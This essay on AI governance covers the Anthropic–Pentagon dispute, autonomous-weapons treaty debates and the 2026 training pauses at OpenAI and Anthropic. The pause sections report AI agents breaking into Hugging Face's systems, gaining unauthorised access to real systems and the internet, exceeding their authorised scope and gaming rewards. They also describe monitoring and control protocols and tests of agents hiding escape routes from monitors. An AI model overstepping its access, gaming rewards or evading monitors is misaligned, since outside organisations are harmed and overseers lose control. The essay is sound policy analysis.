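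Anthropic's best argument is that a use can be lawful and still be beyond what the system can do. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it doesn't establish how often Claude would confuse them. Anthropic has seen the model fail in tests and in other customers' work, and shouldn't have to supply it for a task it expects the model to fail. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from understanding how the models behave and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations.

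This argument would be stronger if it included how often Claude picks the wrong target, under which conditions, and what rate would be low enough. The department also tests models itself and knows far more than Anthropic about the battlefield. Anthropic's second reason for refusing was that dropping the limits would contradict its values, an objection that no test result could answer.

The two arguments are about different decisions. An elected government has the better claim to decide which lawful operations to conduct, but whether a model is reliable enough for one of them should depend on evidence from both sides. Anthropic and the department could agree on a maximum failure rate and a realistic test before either knew the result, as a regulator could for prescriptions. If they still disagreed, Anthropic could decline the contract and the department could buy from another supplier. Both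 would lose something, but neither would need to control the other. The designation goes further because it also affects what other companies can use in their work for the department.

OpenAI's position makes the government's case harder to understand. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If so, the department has accepted limits from OpenAI close to those it refused from Anthropic, though the contracts may differ in wording or in who interprets them. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

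### Meaningful human control

Much of the international debate concerns a different standard from the Pentagon's "appropriate" judgment. Campaigners began to call for "meaningful human control" over weapons around 2013, without agreeing on what it was. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions:

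- Tracking: the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. For example, a ship's gun might be able to fire only at fast objects approaching the ship, in an area of sea with no civilian traffic. Its behaviour depends on the facts its captain cares about, and a captain who knows its limits and turns it on can answer for the result. Such a gun may be under meaningful human control even if it fires by itself.

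People made the decision at the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, but the system failed the tracking condition because its classification didn't respond to the most important fact, that the jet was friendly. It's also doubtful that the system met the tracing condition, because the crew didn't understand how it could go wrong, and the people who did weren't there. The definition therefore explains why the presence of a person isn't enough, which a simple rule about approval can't do.

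The definition is harder to use as a legal test. A weapon can respond to some relevant facts and miss others, and the definition doesn't specify how many it may miss. An army could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming an officer and giving them a short course. A treaty would need something easier to check, such as limits on a weapon's targets, the area it covers and how long it may operate.

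### The case for a treaty and the case against

Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Supporters of a treaty argue that this uncertainty makes it hard to comply with existing law. Before an attack, a commander has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that judgment may be out of date an hour later if a family has walked into the area. The UN human rights office also worries that armed groups and criminals could acquire autonomous weapons that target people.

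The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. A missile-defence system could remain legal under such a treaty because it targets objects.

Opponents of a ban reply that the laws of war already cover these weapons, so a commander who uses one indiscriminately breaks the law today. The United States has argued at the UN that automation can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. If so, a ban might lead to more deaths, but there is too little public evidence to tell. States also can't agree on which systems count as autonomous weapons.

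The hardest problem is probably verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but autonomy depends on how an army sets up a weapon. A drone that asks for approval during an inspection might attack without it after a software update. A country that kept its promise could face an enemy that didn't, and might not find out until a war began. A treaty could still be useful, because the laws of war contain other rules that nobody can verify in advance, such as the ban on attacking civilians. A clear prohibition could influence what companies develop, what armies train for and what courts punish later.

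### The UN talks in November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

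The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed one. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that campaigners blamed Russia, the United States and other major military powers for resisting stronger language. The experts instead have two more years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding.

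Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are understandable, because the new mandate is the first to develop an actual set of rules, but it places no new limit on any weapon before 2028.

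The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a binding protocol. Supporters could negotiate a separate treaty, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the countries best able to build such weapons.

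## AI developers' own agents: the pauses of 2026

Anthropic and the Pentagon could argue over the limits on Claude because one had built the system and the other wanted to use it. When an AI developer puts agents to work on its own research, the same company builds the system, uses it, judges whether it is reliable and profits when the work goes faster. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves to give such agents a lot of autonomy in 2026, then to take some of it back more than once and restore most of it within weeks.

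Much of the possible harm falls on outsiders. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### How much of the work agents do

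Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. That figure doesn't show who decided what to write. A measure Anthropic published in September comes closer, because it rates the company's AI research and development by how far Claude is in charge. Work at the level called AL4, which Claude "leads" and people supervise, rose from under 1% of the total in February to 26% in August.

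Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. A model might overstate how much Claude contributed, and if the rating model changed between February and August, that change could account for part of the rise. People could check the ratings by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check either company's account. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary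 releases of information from companies".

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. Skipping the review would save a fifth of the total time. If Claude writes the change in one hour, skipping the review would save two-thirds. A developer therefore has more reason to cut back on oversight as its agents get faster, even if they make as many errors as before.

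There is some evidence on how well a developer judges its own systems. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, so the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it. One gap was that AI could substantially speed up research, and add to the danger, well before it automated a researcher's whole job.

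METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model had outgrown most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had given the same answer, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed. In earlier research, METR also found that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

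### Pauses and restarts

Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks in artificial "environments" and receives rewards for success. Models often run code and use other tools during this stage, so a developer has to decide how much autonomy to give them long before any customer does.

| Decision | What prompted it | Condition for resuming | State in early December 2026 |
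|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-running model (disclosed in July) | Unwanted actions that its tests had missed | New tests, further training and better monitoring | Limited use restored by July |
| OpenAI pauses RL training for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a new model had dangerous hacking abilities | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Resumed |
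| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL for several weeks (disclosed on 31 August) | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests | Automatic blocking, and manual review of some environments | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its top models for 11 days in September | A research model gained limited internet access | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed on 1 October |
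| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (reported in September) | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Meeting OpenAI's safety criteria | Postponed, with GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic delays the next model's initial training by at least six weeks | No incident | Enough progress on security and alignment by January | Delayed |

OpenAI designed the long-running model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each step such a model takes can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result that nobody would have approved. A list of permitted actions is therefore not enough to limit the model. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The user then decides whether the work may continue,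 so the arrangement still depends on users considering the warnings before they approve.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. But these situations came from the same period of use that had prompted the redesign, so the replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. The lack of serious incidents in the several weeks after the restart is somewhat better evidence, if the monitor would have noticed them.

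OpenAI's summer pauses went further. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped its most advanced models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided for each kind of work whether it could resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model under development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it held back work on Astra that didn't meet its strictest security rules. OpenAI made this decision itself and informed the administration voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

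OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes who must stop a run from then on. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop, unlike with Friday, the office assistant, which went ahead when nobody answered in time. However, OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to be issued, so an agent could carry on for an hour.

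The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, so for a training run that uses $1,000 of computing, c in the cost rule is about $200. Suppose one run in 1,000 causes serious harm without monitoring, and the monitor prevents 90% of that harm. Monitoring is then worth its cost if the harm would exceed about $222,000, and a break-in at another company could easily cost that much. But if the victim bears most of that cost, a developer that counts only its own losses might still conclude that monitoring isn't worthwhile.

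OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. The company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and called it its "most aligned model to date". In tests modelled on the July break-in, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in safety tests, and OpenAI dropped its October release.

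The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was investigating its agents' conduct on US government websites. OpenAI said it expected further pauses to be necessary as the technology develops.

To decide whether training could resume, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding it from the monitors. This does not mean that no route exists. Training resumed with internet access blocked.

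METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had started to restrict its own training before the summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training in February after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. By spring, staff were producing RL environments faster than the company could vet them. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems and readmitted those only after they were repaired.

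Experimental evidence indicates that this sort of check matters. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments where it could earn the reward by cheating. In simulations, this model was more willing than the company's ordinary models to take harmful actions to succeed at a task. Anthropic suspects that flaws it had failed to remove contributed to the incidents in July. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, and the company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

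On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL for several weeks. The dates suggest that this pause had already begun when the article appeared. Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's, so its two statements don't strictly conflict, but outsiders could hardly have guessed from the first that Anthropic had paused any training. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

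The company's latest delay is different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that initial training of its next flagship model would start in January instead of November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he would extend the delay if security progress fell short, but that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

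Neither company has stopped developing or releasing models. Employees of both told Axios in November that some unreleased models were harder to control, and that colleagues were discussing whether to keep future models inside the company or stop training more advanced ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk. This fits the events of the summer, when models that were not on sale caused much of the trouble.

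### The case for leaving it to the developer

A developer knows its systems best and can stop them fastest. No regulator could have decided within 30 minutes whether an alert at OpenAI was a false alarm. The pauses also show that a developer will sometimes accept great expense and delays to its research, as OpenAI says it did.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against letting the industry police itself while it races for customers and investors. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Companies can also easily withdraw their promises, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would merely change who leads.

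Developers could avoid that problem by agreeing on a common limit. In November, Pachocki proposed a ceiling on capability that would apply until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a short piece of text). Its logarithm is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On a sample of OpenAI's code, this logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but he doesn't know which capabilities they would be.

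A ceiling of this kind could miss a lot of progress. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. Scores from different companies also aren't directly comparable, because the companies use different data and divide text differently. Pachocki himself wants to combine several measures. A limit on capability would also leave open how much autonomy to give the models below it.

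### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and check whether it follows its own safety rules. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

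Embedded evaluators could correct some of the problems with self-assessment. They could check whether a pause was already under way when the company denied needing one, or test a fix instead of relying on the company's word. The pilot review by METR and Redwood suggests that outsiders find weaknesses the developer has missed. But finding a problem doesn't give them the power to stop a run, and a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Evaluators who confirm that a company follows its rules also can't make up for rules that are too weak. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate even if every rival adopts them.

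Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Illinois has put outside audits into state law, which a developer can't abandon as easily as a pledge.

An auditor needs a standard, and there is no agreed one for how much an agent may do inside the company that built it. For example, an auditor might confirm that OpenAI pages three teams after an alert but be unable to judge whether 30 minutes is too long. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. An annual audit of a system that changes every few weeks would mostly describe versions no longer in use.

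A national regulator could set the standard and enforce it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore proposes principles for a federal law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists them:

- companies assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it
- government agencies or authorised third parties test models and can block those with unacceptable risks
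- embedded evaluators check safety measures as they operate
- a new model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it may develop its own successor without human involvement
- regulators can block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds if the safeguards don't match

Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which staff can't use a new model for research into the next one's capabilities. A fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up. Suppose each model helps to build the next in 60 days. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 74 days, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to 150. If automation then cuts the 60 days to 10, the cycle takes 24 days with the 14-day wait and 100 with the 90-day wait. The work is six times as fast, but the whole cycle is only about three times as fast with the 14-day wait and one and a half times as fast with the 90-day wait. The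 effect is weaker if the previous model can do most of the same work during the wait.

One objection to binding rules comes from Amodei's own earlier writing. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* says he wanted to begin with transparency laws because overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater" and are hard to undo. *Transformer* replied that governments are slow and that Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. In his new proposal, Amodei largely concedes the point. The worry about bad rules remains, though, because a regulator would have to choose its thresholds using the same patchy evidence as everyone else.

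Others think he still asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei opposes a full pause because AI has benefits, because authoritarian states might build it first, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which again leaves the judgment to Anthropic.

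I think the case for outside authority is strongest for restarts. A company has to be able to stop a dangerous run at once, and an unnecessary stop mostly harms the company. A restart can usually wait a few days, and the company's interest in speed is most likely to distort its judgment when it decides whether to restart. The September pause would have given an outside body time to check the fixes before 1 October. As with the Utah renewals, the company and that body should agree on the test before they see the results. Waiting could do harm in an emergency such as a fast-spreading cyberattack, so the rule would need a narrow exception for defensive work.

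### Whether to aim for full autonomy

All these arrangements assume that agents will take over more of the research and that someone has to control how fast. In a 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued against giving agents full autonomy, which they defined as the ability to write and run their own code beyond any limits set in advance. They compared the benefits and risks of agents at several levels of autonomy, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. Safety worried them most, because an unsafe agent can kill people and damage other things people value, such as privacy. They favored partly autonomous agents that people can control. They also cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by checking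 other warning systems.

OpenAI is working towards something close to what they oppose. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) sets out the aim of safely building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Faster research could bring scientific benefits sooner. OpenAI also argues that safety work has to be automated to keep up, and expects models soon to do most security work, including defence against other models. Its September test partly supports this, because the agents found real flaws that people had not found. But agents that search for flaws could overlook some or fail to report them, so OpenAI would need another way to check how many they miss.

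How well people can check an AI's work probably matters as much as how much autonomy it has. In November, a mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. He had produced it with help from a research version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, said they had formally verified it. If a proof passes such a check, it hardly matters how independently the AI worked, as long as it stayed within its sandbox.

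There is no such test for a new AI model. Its developers can measure how it behaves in the situations they think of, but both companies found in 2026 that their tests had missed serious problems. It could therefore be reasonable to give an automated researcher wide freedom to look for proofs but much less freedom to train its successor. OpenAI could build such a system by its target date without giving it the full autonomy that Mitchell and her colleagues oppose, as long as people still decide what it trains and when it restarts.
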